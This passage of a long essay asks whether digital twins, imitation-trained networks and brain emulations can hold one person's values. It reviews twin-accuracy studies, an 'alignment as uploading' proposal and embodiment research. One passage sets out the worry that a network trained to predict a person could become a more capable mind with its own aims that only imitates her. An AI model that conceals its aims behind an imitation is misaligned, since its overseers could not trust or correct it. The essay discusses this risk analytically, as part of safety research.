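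Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the study afterwards. They have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

### Matching a population and matching a person

A set of copies can reproduce the overall split of answers in a population and still be poor copies of the individuals in it. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 70 would answer yes to a question and 30 would answer no. If their 100 copies also give 70 yeses and 30 noes, but those answers are assigned at random, on average only 58 per cent of the copies will agree with their originals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If every copy answered yes, 70 per cent would agree with their originals, but the set would badly misrepresent the population.

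Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of whether twins match individuals. They used twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, opinions and reasoning. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes, and gave the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each answer came to the person's own, and the twins scored 0.748 out of 1. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

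The extra information did help the twins' answers reflect differences between people. The average correlation across people between the twins' answers and those of their originals was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins, though both are weak. Correlation can improve without accuracy. For example, if two people rate themselves 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins' answers are in the right order but each is still off by a point. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

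Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic model and got a better result. Their fullest copies agreed with the right person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic model 64 per cent. The two studies used different models and records, but the difference in questions probably also affected the results. Park's survey asked for opinions much like those already in the record, while many of Peng's studies put people in new situations. Values often matter most in new situations, so I give Peng's result more weight here.

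Other recent work also finds that individuals are harder to match than groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly about 84 per cent of the time, counting cases where its answer did not change as half correct. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested digital copies of people in a panel of Dutch households and recommends the most caution when predicting individuals. The copies did better on politics, values, religion and family than on questions about lived experience. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality often stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low while missing what is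 distinctive about a person.

### Two donors and a newsletter

Even a copy that predicted every recorded choice might have the wrong values. Suppose the nurse and a colleague each give £20 a month to a hospice, and the hospital prints the donors' names in its newsletter. Their records are identical, but the nurse gives because she thinks she ought to, while her colleague gives because she likes seeing her name in print.

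The difficulty is easy to write down. Let *d* be how much a donor cares about duty and *r* how much she cares about reputation. Let *w* be 1 if other people will know about the gift and 0 if they won't. Then

reason to give = d + r × w

Suppose a donor gives whenever the total is more than 8. The nurse has d = 10 and r = 0, while her colleague has d = 0 and r = 10. While the newsletter prints names, *w* is 1 and both totals are 10. Ten more years of the same records would show only that d and r add up to more than 8. If the newsletter stops printing names, the nurse's total is still 10, but her colleague's total falls to 0 and the colleague stops giving.

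Real people differ in a similar way. Simpson and Willer (2008), in *Altruism and Indirect Reciprocity*, found that people with mainly selfish preferences behaved generously only when their reputation was at stake, while altruists tended to be generous either way. People also gave others less credit for public generosity than for private generosity, so they seem to know that a public gift is weak evidence of good motives. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, cite field and laboratory studies in which people were more generous in public. Most people presumably have both selfish and altruistic motives.

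If the colleague gives to the hospice to see her name in the newsletter, she might still sincerely tell an interviewer that she gives out of duty. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins matched people less well on questions where some answers would make a better impression than others, and the twins seemed more inclined to give the respectable answer. A copy of the colleague might therefore keep giving after the newsletter stopped printing names, even though she would stop, and so it would not have her values.

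More varied records would help. An anonymous donation on a bank statement is better evidence of duty than another year of newsletters. A researcher could also arrange tests, such as a collection where nobody sees who gives. If a copy would make the same choices as the original in every possible situation, it would have the same dispositions to choose. But a record covers only the situations that came up, and people often behave differently when they know they are being recorded.

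### Training a copy from scratch

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay published online in 2025, proposes a more ambitious form of imitation. The goal is to build a powerful AI that shares one person's values, and the essay suggests that copying the person may be the only way to do it. On this view, a person's values may be about as complicated as their whole mind, in which case the only way to work out exactly what the nurse would want is to run something very like her mind.

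The proposal is to start with an untrained neural network and teach it to predict what a particular person will do in the circumstances they face. Besides a record of those circumstances, the network would receive recordings from the person's brain and body. It should have to predict only the person, never the outside world. In other words, the information it receives, F, must screen off the rest of the world, W:

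P(action | F, W) = P(action | F)

Once the network has learned F, knowing more about the world would not improve its prediction of what the person does. But suppose the nurse hurries to a bed because she hears a patient cough, and the recording has no sound. The network would then have to predict when patients cough, so part of what it learned would be about the ward rather than about her. The author considers this the biggest obstacle to the plan and says training would need a very carefully built environment.

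The brain recordings are a response to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He compares a network trained to predict people to an alien actress, who must be cleverer than the person she plays. Predicting the nurse well means estimating how likely she is to say each thing she might say, which can take far more computation than producing one of them. Training might therefore produce a mind that is more capable than hers and has its own aims, but imitates her.

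This difficulty disappears if the nurse's next action is certain, because producing it and predicting it are then the same task. Recordings from her brain would make her next action more certain to the network, so a plain model of the nurse could do well without a cleverer predictor behind it. But a very recent recording might show a decision she had already made, and the network could just read the decision from the recording. The author therefore suggests supplying older and older recordings as training goes on, so that the network has to learn how she reaches her decisions.

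If this worked, the network would respond to a new situation much as the nurse's own brain would, and so would want what she would want. The author accepts that it might fail for strongly indexical values, which would have to refer to the copy instead of the original. One commenter was sceptical because trained networks are notoriously unreliable in situations unlike those they trained on. The author replied that they are improving and that the problem looks tractable, but the essay reports no experiment. The author also acknowledges that the network would have to imitate someone who is still learning, and that there is not yet a good theory of how to do this.

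Tests of digital twins provide little evidence about whether the plan would work, because the twins are built on large, already trained models. The author warns against starting with such a model because it could be much cleverer than the person from the outset. Peng's results suggest the warning is sensible. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly where their originals made mistakes, and their answers showed more trust in other people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the later stages of training used to produce chat models make them less like people. An untrained network would start without these habits, but it would have to learn everything from one person. The nurse's words alone would be far too few, so the brain recordings would have to supply much of the rest.

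### What brain recordings could add

Brain recordings might also help with the two donors. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (2025) reviews 32 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the areas that hold learned values, seems to reflect how much a person values acts such as giving to charity. Another area, the temporoparietal junction, becomes more active when people think about what others intend.

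Neither signal alone would identify the colleague's motive. A strong value signal would show that she wanted to give, but not whether she was thinking about the hospice's patients or about her colleagues reading the newsletter. Researchers could compare her brain activity when they promised to print her name with her activity when they promised not to. A large drop in the second case would be good evidence that she cared about reputation, though researchers might learn as much by watching whether she still gave. Recordings would be more useful if she gave both times but for different reasons. Even then, she would know that researchers were watching her, and they could not reliably infer one person's motives from findings about groups.

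Recordings could narrow the gap more generally, because a network that must match the nurse's brain activity as well as her behaviour has fewer ways to be wrong. With detailed enough recordings, such a network might differ little from an emulation. That is a long way off, since networks trained on recordings still struggle to predict even a worm's brain activity.

### Asking a copy for advice

Some purposes don't require an exact copy. If the nurse had a severe stroke and her family had to decide whether she would want a risky operation, a copy made from a long interview could give them another opinion. That opinion should be judged against the family's own guesses rather than perfect knowledge of her wishes. Before any stroke, the nurse could test the copy by privately answering a few hundred questions and seeing whether it or her daughter predicted her answers better. The essay suggests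 an even more limited use for an emulation made by imitation, in which someone runs it for twenty seconds to find out whether they are about to reason in a way they would soon regret.

The family would most need the copy's advice where the nurse's views were unusual, but present copies tend towards the typical views of people like her. Her faith may make this worse. Peng's twins were more accurate for people who attended religious services moderately often than for those at either extreme. In Park's study, most accuracy gaps between groups shrank or stayed about the same when the copies had fuller records, but the gap by religious attendance grew. Like the model trained on a diary, the copy might also invent plausible answers, and the family might not notice.

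Even a copy that gave excellent advice would not necessarily have the nurse's values. In Park's study, one language model played all 1,052 people and answered no more than four survey questions at a time. Given an atheist's transcript instead of the nurse's, the same model would produce arguments against God just as readily. It has information about what she cares about, but nothing in it depends on whether her daughter is safe. It also lacks her systems for producing new wants. If her daughter had a baby, the model could write the baby a touching letter, but it would draw mostly on what grandmothers tend to say.

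A defender of behavioural copies could reply that this objection applies to a model playing a part, and that a network trained from scratch on the nurse's words and behaviour would have no character but hers. If it made her choices in new situations and came to care about new people as she would have, it would be hard to deny that it had her dispositions, though it might still feel nothing. I think that reply is right about such a network, but the copies people can make today are models playing a part.

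## Do values need a living body?

A language model playing the nurse has no body, and neither would a perfect copy of her brain. Many critics think uploading fails for this reason, but their arguments differ. Some say that hunger, touch, tiredness and other bodily states shape what people value, so a brain cut off from them would come to value other things. The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave this view its best-known scientific form. More radical critics say that only an organism that must keep itself alive can value anything. Others argue that nobody could identify a mind as a pattern apart from its body, or that uploading confuses a description of a mind with the mind itself.

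### Causal and constitutive dependence

Values might depend on the body either causally or constitutively. The heat of water on a gas stove depends causally on the flame, but an electric element would heat it just as well. The water itself depends constitutively on hydrogen, because hydrogen is part of what water is and nothing else can stand in for it.

Let m stand for everything in the nurse's brain, b for the state of the rest of her body, s for the signals her brain receives from it, and v for her values. If the dependence is causal, then

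s = G(b)

v = F(m, s)

If the dependence is causal, a person's body affects her values only through the signals it sends to her brain, so anything else that produced the same signals would leave her values unchanged. If the dependence is constitutive, having a living body is part of what it is for her to have those values, along with her brain's activity and the signals it receives. An emulation could then match her brain's activity, receive every signal her brain would have received, and still lack her values.

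Writers on the subject often shift between claims about what causes our thoughts and claims about what makes us who we are. Stephen Downes criticizes Melanie Challenger for doing this in an article that says intelligent action arises from bodies that must preserve the conditions they need to exist. He thinks the central question is whether someone could emulate the body's signals and send them to a free-standing brain.

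In a passage that Hanna quotes in *Minding the Body*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that the body's role in consciousness may be only causal. If conscious experience requires very fast processing, and the rest of the body filters out fast signals before they reach the brain, then bodily signals can drive that processing but can't be part of it. This argument is less convincing for values, because people hold them for years, and a hormone that rises and falls over a month is not obviously too slow to be part of valuing.

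| Objection | Kind of dependence | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs and feelings shape values | Causal | An emulated body that sends the right signals |
| A mind cannot be identified apart from its body | Constitutive, but mainly about who the emulation is | No technology, though the values might still match |
| Uploading mistakes a description for a mind | Constitutive in its conclusion, though much of the evidence is causal | Better measurement, in part |
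| Only an organism that keeps itself alive can value anything | Constitutive | No scanner or computer |

### A forum argument about love

A short online exchange shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of dependence. In *Four visions of transformative AI success* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses, among other things, building AI from emulations of unusually decent people. A reader, Lichdar, objected that "love, caring and family all are part and parcel of the biological body", and wrote that digital minds would face different evolutionary pressures and would not consider those things important.

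Byrnes replied that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can love. He argued that if a perfect emulation replaced such a person's brain, with similar channels for input and output, it would surely still love. Lichdar answered that a living being needs comfort and dies easily, so it has good reason to express love and win care from others, while a digital copy of the same brain would at once have other concerns, such as getting a better body. Lichdar also asked whether a copy of Byrnes would still be recognisably him on a steady drip of cocaine, even though only the brain's inputs would have changed.

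Byrnes thought this was strong evidence for the view Lichdar was attacking, because cocaine changes how the brain works. He compared Lichdar's argument to denying that a car's engine produces torque because it would produce a different torque at the bottom of the ocean. Lichdar accepted the comparison but concluded that a mind is the product of its whole environment, and that uploading it would be like putting the engine in the ocean. Byrnes had already said he didn't plan to continue the discussion.

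Byrnes's quadriplegic example shows that love does not require control of one's limbs. It does not show that love is possible without a body, because a quadriplegic person still has a heartbeat, a gut, hormones and an immune system. Byrnes also keeps similar inputs in his version of the emulation, so he assumes that something supplies them.

Lichdar established that copying a brain exactly is not enough to determine how a person's values will develop. But the prediction that the emulation's concerns would change at once is hard to believe. If the nurse won the lottery, she would no longer need her salary, but she wouldn't immediately stop caring about her patients. Changes in a person's needs usually change their values slowly, through learning. The account of love as a way to win care also fits poorly with the nurse's feelings about her daughter, since for years she gave almost all the care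 between them.

Byrnes is right that cocaine alters signalling between neurons, so the drugged brain is identical only in its wiring. This is a good reason to emulate the brain's chemistry, which a wiring map leaves out, but it is no reason to think that the emulation needs real chemicals.

Neither of them made full use of the engine analogy. An engine that fails in the sea will run on a test bench that supplies air and fuel, even though the bench is not a car. If brains are like engines in this respect, an emulation needs a suitable substitute for the body. Lichdar allowed that replicating all the biological conditions might "perhaps" work in theory, but insisted that substrate matters massively. The exchange doesn't support that stronger claim, because all its examples are about causes.

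### What an emulated body would include

The 2017 blog post *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* gives the usual reply to the causal objection. It agrees that brains have strong expectations about the body they are in, and concludes that a copied mind would need a body, either a virtual one in a virtual world or a robot one much like the original. Engineers could copy the person's entire nervous system or provide a new one that sent similar signals.

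For values, the inside of the body probably matters more than its arms and legs. At a minimum, the emulation would need something to stand in for these:

| Part of the body | What reaches the brain | How it might affect values |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones | Chemicals in the blood, such as cortisol, thyroid hormone and oestrogen | They alter energy, sexual desire and the response to stress over hours or months |
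| Gut | Nerve signals about fullness, and hormones that raise or lower hunger | They help determine how rewarding food is at that moment |
| Immune system | Signalling proteins that cells release during an infection | They bring on the tiredness and wish to be left alone that come with illness |
| Heart and blood vessels | Nerve signals about blood pressure, which change with every beat | They contribute to feelings of fear, excitement and calm |

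On the causal view only the signals count, so engineers wouldn't have to model every liver cell. Some of those signals travel through relatively few fibres. The blog post's author notes in a comment that the optic nerve has only about a million, far fewer than the connections between regions of the brain. Hormones are harder to model because they travel in the blood and act wherever cells have the right receptors, so the engineers would have to know where those receptors are.

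They could not play back a recording of the nurse's body, either. When she is frightened, her brain speeds up her heart and then senses the faster beat. If her daughter rang in tears while the recording supplied a slow, resting heartbeat, the emulation would receive a signal that the nurse's brain had rarely received in such a moment. So the emulated body has to respond to the emulated brain, and both have to respond to the world.

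The post's author also thinks that engineers could replace the body, the lower brainstem and the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement. This would leave far less to emulate, since fewer than 25 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside those two brain regions. But replacing the lower brainstem looks unwise here, because signals from the heart and gut enter the brain mainly through it. Anyone who replaced it would need to know exactly what it passes on to the systems above it that produce hunger, comfort and fear.

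The author argues that much of the body is dispensable, citing patients who lost some of its signals and mentally remained the same people. A reader objected that these patients had already learned from the parts they lost, and that people who never had the connections would make a fairer test. That is a good objection if the question is whether a mind could develop without a body. It matters much less for an emulation of the nurse, because her brain also spent decades learning in a body before the scan, so patients who lost signals as adults are the better comparison.

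The first substitute bodies might be poor. The Conversation's *Silicon soul* notes that each human eye has about five million cones and 100 million rods, followed by several layers of cells that process the image before it reaches the brain. Robot bodies with cruder senses and movements would affect the minds that used them. This is a serious practical problem, but better engineering would reduce it, as one would expect if the mind's dependence on the body is causal.

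A harder decision is which body to give the emulation. If the nurse were scanned while dying of cancer, her hormones, immune system and painkillers would all be affecting what she wanted. Engineers would presumably give the emulation a healthy body, perhaps like the one she had at 40. That seems kind, but it would change some of her priorities on the first day, so the emulation would not be an exact copy of the woman who consented.

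### The book and its reader

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, denies that a self can be copied. Like Goldwater, he considers the comparison between a mind and a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. He objects that it leaves out the reader. Two people can read the same page at the same pace, thinking of nothing else, without becoming one person. He argues that a mind needs a self as a book needs a reader, and that a scan cannot copy the self because it copies only information, which the self is not.

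He also denies that the self is just the brain, writing that it is people who love and laugh, not brains. He accepts that brain damage disturbs the mind, but says this doesn't prove that the brain produces the mind. He compares it to painting a window black, which stops us seeing through it even though the window never produced our sight. This comparison doesn't fit the evidence from treated patients very well, because black paint only blocks a view, whereas Mr B.'s electrodes seem to have replaced his taste in music with a different one.

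Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, makes a narrower version of the objection. He says the main problem with uploading is its assumption that individual minds could still be told apart after being reduced to formal patterns. He considers the question of whether a machine could be conscious secondary to this problem, and functionalism unrelated to it. Theories of embodiment imply that a mind's identity depends on the details of the physical thing it belongs to, but Cappuccio asks whether they can refute the assumption. According to *A Critical Study on the Mind Uploading Hypothesis*, he concludes that uploading would at best produce a mind with the same qualities, never numerically the same mind.

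If he is right, the nurse does not survive, but most of her values could still carry over, as they could on Goldwater's view. The exceptions are her indexical values, which were already a problem in the case of two mothers and one daughter.

Hauskeller makes a related point that does bear on what the emulation would value. He cites thought experiments by Jorge Luis Borges and Arthur Danto in which two indistinguishable works are about different things. Similarly, an emulation of the nurse that telephones her real daughter loves that girl. If engineers placed it in a simulated town with a simulated daughter, the feeling might be identical, but it would be much less clear whom the emulation loved. To keep loving the right person, it would need contact with her, but a telephone line can provide that without a living body.

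Hauskeller's last argument is that it would be hard or impossible to love a program, even a conscious one, because we love people for how they hold a knife or sip their tea. At best, he says, a "stripped-down, rudimentary self" would survive. Someone who values being held by her daughter should take this seriously. But people stay in love through years of letters and telephone calls, and a virtual body with the nurse's gestures would give her daughter much more than that. Hauskeller regards whether an emulation could be conscious as an empirical question, which nobody can settle until someone builds one.

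### The map and the territory

The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, thinks no experiment is needed. He says a mind can be uploaded only if it is separable from its material, and only a rule-governed pattern could be separated in this way. But he argues that researchers arrive at such patterns by leaving things out of a continuous tangle of chemical, electrical and mechanical events in living tissue. Treating the pattern as the mind therefore mistakes an abstraction for the real thing, an error that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described in 1925. Jaeger gave the argument as a talk in Vienna in February 2026, and it also appeared as Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026).

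Comparing an emulation to a map is only partly fair, because a running emulation would do things, such as answer the telephone and advise patients. It would also be a physical process. In their debate *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, McKeown and Lawrence (2021) both accept that minds must have some physical basis, although they disagree about a good deal else. McKeown argues that a mind does need a body, but admits that his argument strictly shows only that it needs something physical, and a computer is physical. He adds that people may come to count new kinds of things as bodies. An emulation is therefore more than a description, and the question for Jaeger is whether the pattern it runs leaves out anything that matters.

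His answer starts from how a cell maintains itself. Enzymes, which are proteins, help join amino acids into chains. The chains fold into working proteins only if conditions inside the cell are right. Some of those proteins sit in the cell's outer membrane and pump chemicals in and out, which keeps the conditions right. Each process depends on the others, so the cell continually makes itself. A computer, by contrast, gets its hardware from a factory and its rules from programmers. Even if its software ran the factory, something else would have to build the factory's machines.

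Jaeger follows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen in concluding that nobody can list in advance everything a cell might do, and that no simulation will capture all of its possible futures. He acknowledges that Rosen's claim is controversial. Even if it is true, an emulation may not need to capture all those futures. The nurse will live only one of hers, and the emulation only has to do what she might have done. The claim is more worrying for slow changes. If her neurons would respond to ten years of new experience in ways that no model includes, the emulation's values would develop differently from hers. That would be a causal failure, and it might be large or small.

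Other parts of the essay are weaker. Jaeger says that engineers would have to replace neurons while the brain was working, because any interruption would be lethal. Yet patients usually recover from surgery in which cooling stops the brain's electrical activity, and the difficulty would not affect someone who emulated a preserved brain. Jaeger also calls the theory behind uploading untestable in principle, but then challenges its supporters to prove him wrong by replacing some neurons.

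### Why being alive might matter

Jaeger's account of the cell better supports a different conclusion, that self-maintenance makes valuing possible. The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this idea in the twentieth century. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only by constantly replacing its own material, and if it stops, it dies. It therefore has needs, and things can go well or badly for it. According to EBSCO's summary, *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas*, he held that values come from living organisms themselves and that even freedom begins with metabolism.

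The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson built on this work. They often use the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food, and worth swimming towards, only because the bacterium has to feed itself, and not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry. Froese (2017), in *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, extends the argument to computers. He says an organism's life matters to it because it has to keep itself going from moment to moment and nothing could replace it. He warns that there will be no functionalist solution to the problem of meaning.

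Applied to an emulation, the argument goes like this:

1. Something can matter to a system only if things can go well or badly from the system's own point of view.
2. A system has such a point of view only if it must keep producing itself or cease to exist.
3. An emulation does not produce itself, because other people build and repair the machine it runs on.
4. So nothing matters to an emulation, and it has no values.

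If this is right, adding a simulated gut and heartbeat would achieve nothing. A simulated bacterium swimming towards simulated sugar does not feed anything.

Premise 2 is plausible for food, warmth and danger, but much less so for the things the nurse cares about most. She might give her life for her daughter, and she wants the hospice to stay open after her own death. Jonas did not reduce life to self-preservation, so his followers can reply that needs came first and higher concerns grew out of them. This may well be true as history, but premise 2 is about what valuing requires now. Perhaps only creatures that had to stay alive could have come to love their children. The emulation would be a copy of such a creature, and the argument doesn't show that love ends when the need to stay alive does.

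### Deletion and unpaid bills

One could also deny premise 3 by arguing that an emulation has a lot to lose. Its owner could delete it, or give it so little computing power that it thought for only an hour a year. But the possibility of ending isn't enough to make anything matter to it, since a photograph can burn and nothing matters to a photograph. Froese's criterion is that an organism actively adapts when it could passively fall apart.

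Suppose, then, that the nurse's emulation pays for its computing with its wages from the hospital's advice line. If it quits, it can no longer pay and stops running. It knows this, dislikes it, and takes extra shifts when electricity prices go up. Its existence depends on what it does, much as the nurse's did.

An emulation can be restored from a backup, so a critic could say that it still isn't irreplaceable. But people could choose not to keep a backup, and even an emulation that has one could lose a daughter who doesn't.

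Jaeger's position suggests a better reply, which is that the emulation pays for its upkeep but doesn't make its own parts the way the nurse's cells do. This is a real difference, though it is hard to see why the nurse's love should depend on it. A newborn baby has a point of view even though it relies on other people for food and warmth, so the critic can't require an organism to look after itself in any everyday sense. The critic can still require that its cells build proteins and repair membranes, but yeast cells do that too, and yeast doesn't love anyone. So making its own parts can't be sufficient for an organism to value things as the nurse does, and the arguments that it is necessary rest mostly on the fact that every creature known to value anything is alive.

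It is also unclear what would count as evidence either way. A commenter on *Head in the cloud*, an online essay against uploading, says that whether an artificial system is "alive" is purely a matter of definition, because people who disagree about it would not expect to observe anything different. That conclusion is too hasty if being alive affects feeling, but the commenter seems right about dispositions to choose, which show in what the emulation does.

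Jaeger allows that life could exist in very different chemistries, and rejects only machines that keep software and hardware separate. This leaves open the possibility that engineers might one day grow an artificial organism that makes and repairs itself, and give it the structure of the nurse's brain, though no one knows how to begin. The organism would also be as mortal as she is, and nobody could back it up, so it would not offer what most people want from uploading.

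### Artificial organs

Artificial organs test whether the argument from self-maintenance proves too much. A patient with a mechanical heart depends on a battery and on the company that makes the spare parts. If a person can value things only by keeping her own body going, it would seem to follow that this patient values her daughter a little less after the operation. Hauskeller, who rejects uploading, says that he would still be there if he were unconscious and an artificial heart were helping to pump his blood.

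A follower of Jonas can agree, because the patient as a whole is still an organism that maintains itself, and she uses the mechanical heart as she uses food. The reply works for one organ. But suppose the nurse is in intensive care, where a ventilator moves air in and out of her lungs, a dialysis machine cleans her blood, a pump delivers insulin, and a drip feeds her through a vein. She does far less than a healthy person to keep herself alive. Yet she may want to see her daughter more than ever, and nobody at the bedside would think she cared less with each new machine.

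A follower of Jonas could say that there is a threshold beyond which replacing living parts with machines ends a person's capacity to value things. Hauskeller makes a similar point about the self. Water cools gradually but freezes at a definite temperature, and a series of small replacements might likewise end in a sudden loss. Someone still has to say where the threshold is. The brain is the most natural place, since machines can take over the work of many other organs while the patient goes on caring about things.

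Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, dispute this argument. In the thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connect it to a supercomputer that sends it the impulses it would normally receive. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that any vat able to do this properly would amount to a surrogate body, and that the brain inside it would be an embodied agent in the world. On their view, the patient in intensive care has a body, however many machines it includes, and a body need not be made of flesh as long as it performs the same functions.

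They would still reject an emulated body, because they hold that consciousness requires a living one, and a simulated heart keeps no cells alive. But the emulation has no cells that need a heart. Once we accept that machines can do the work of the other organs, the remaining objection is that the neurons themselves must be alive. Biological naturalists make the same claim, and it casts more doubt on whether an emulation of the nurse would feel love than on whether it would keep choosing as she does.

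## What happens to people's values when signals from the body are lost or changed?

Nobody can study a bodiless emulation, but doctors treat many people whose brains no longer receive some of the body's usual signals. If values depend heavily on those signals, these patients should choose badly or stop caring about things that used to matter to them. Researchers have also asked whether people come to want different things after taking a drug that imitates a hormone or receiving another person's heart.

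### The somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known theory of how bodily signals guide choice came from Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the areas that hold learned values. One patient, known as EVR, lost this area on both sides of the brain after a tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review of the theory, reports that he scored normally or better on tests of intellect but could no longer plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

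Such patients also show and feel less emotion than their situation would normally call for, and Damasio suspected that this was why they chose so badly. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that when someone considers an option, the brain recreates the bodily state that went with similar situations in the past, such as a tight stomach or a faster heartbeat. This "somatic marker" labels the option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing. The person can then rule out most options immediately and reason carefully about the rest.

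Suppose a manager offers the nurse an extra shift on the evening of her daughter's school concert. On Damasio's account, the thought of missing the concert would bring back some of the bodily reaction she had the last time she let her daughter down, and she might refuse before asking what the shift paid. Without markers, she would have to either compare every option by logic alone, which Damasio expects to be slow and prone to error, or choose on impulse.

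Damasio describes two ways for the brain to produce a marker. In the "body loop", the heart, gut and muscles change and the brain senses the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain areas that sense the body take on the same pattern directly, without any change in the body. He thinks the body loop evolved first but that people may now use the "as if" loop more often. If they do, an accurate copy of the nurse's brain would keep many of her markers, even without a body. If good choices usually require the body loop, the emulation would need a simulated body from the start.

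### The card game

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that Damasio's group designed. Players start with $2,000 of play money and choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks that look the same. Nobody tells them how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | $250 lost |
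| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | $250 gained |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gained |

In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mainly from A and B. Later experiments measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players developed a slight sweat before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they reacted normally after losing money. In one experiment, researchers stopped ten healthy players every ten cards to ask what they knew. Both the sweating and the better choices began before the players could say which decks were bad. Half of the patients in that experiment worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

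Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this evidence in 2004. They found that players can consciously work out more about the game than Damasio's group had assumed. As Dunn and colleagues explain, the win on each deck never changes, so a player only has to keep track of the penalties. Maia and McClelland also objected to calling decks A and B bad from the start. Five cards without a penalty leave a player $500 up on deck B, compared with $250 on deck D, so the player has good reason to stay with B until the big loss arrives.

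The sweating might also be a result of the choice. In a similar game for monkeys, skin responses occurred while the animals waited for a reward, after they had already decided. About a fifth of healthy adults also do badly at the task, though presumably not all of them run their lives as EVR did. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, the theory's defenders reply that none of these criticisms refutes it, and that Damasio never said markers had to be unconscious or replace reasoning. That is fair, but the game still shows only that bodily responses and good choices tend to occur together. A better test is whether people choose worse when the signals are missing.

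### Spinal injury and autonomic failure

Three conditions come closest to providing that test, and each removes different things.

| Condition | What patients lose | What still reaches the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Movement and feeling below the injury, and signals that travel up the cord | Hormones, and signals from the face and the vagus nerve, which runs outside the cord |
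| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses, such as changes in heart rate and blood pressure | Signals from the muscles and skin |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement | Much bodily sensation, including pain |

The oldest studies of spinal injury are about emotion. In the nineteenth century William James argued that we are afraid of a bear because we run from it, which suggests that people who cannot feel their bodies should have weaker emotions. George Hohmann reported in 1966 that people with spinal injuries did. Later findings are mixed. Dunn and colleagues cite Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) among the studies in which injury sometimes reduced the intensity of emotion, and Cobos and colleagues as an exception. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses more recent work by Pistoia and colleagues, in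 which people with complete injuries had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes but recognised emotions in faces normally.

Spinal injury may well dull some feelings, but that doesn't mean it changes what people care about. A mother whose injury dulled her fear could still wait up when her daughter was late home, though she might reach that decision in a different way. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites a 2019 study in which patients relied more on working out what another person felt and less on sharing the feeling.

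The most direct study of decisions is *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001). People with complete spinal cord injuries at the sixth vertebra of the neck played the card game as well as healthy people. North and O'Carroll suggested that hormones and nerves outside the spinal cord might matter more for choice than signals that travel up it. The patients also had time to adapt, perhaps by using the "as if" loop more, so a test soon after the injury might have found a problem.

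In 2004, Heims and colleagues tested six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that control the body's automatic responses degenerate, usually from middle age. These patients should have been short of somatic markers, but they chose from the good decks more often than the healthy comparison group did. A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, but that cannot explain why the patients did better. Six people is a small sample, and Heims and colleagues pointed out that signals from the muscles were intact. Even so, the result counts against the view that good choices require a responsive heart and gut.

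Evidence from autonomic failure is harder to interpret because the disease may also weaken the "as if" loop, through which the brain simulates bodily states. In 2003, Critchley and colleagues found in brain scans that 15 patients with long-standing autonomic failure had less grey matter than healthy people in the insula and anterior cingulate, which help represent the state of the body. This may be because those areas had received too little input for years. In the note *Pure Autonomic Failure*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says that such patients' brains still make predictions about the body, but the body can no longer correct them. An emulation with no simulated body would be in a similar position. If it had the brain's update rules, the parts of it that represent the body might change over several years, even if its choices were normal at first.

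Two weak findings point the other way. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disease that reduces signals from the body, did slightly worse at the card game than healthy people, but by 2006 the researchers had published this only in conference abstracts. In another study, epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve played the game once with the stimulation secretly on and once with it off. They improved more during the game when it was on, but their overall scores were no different.

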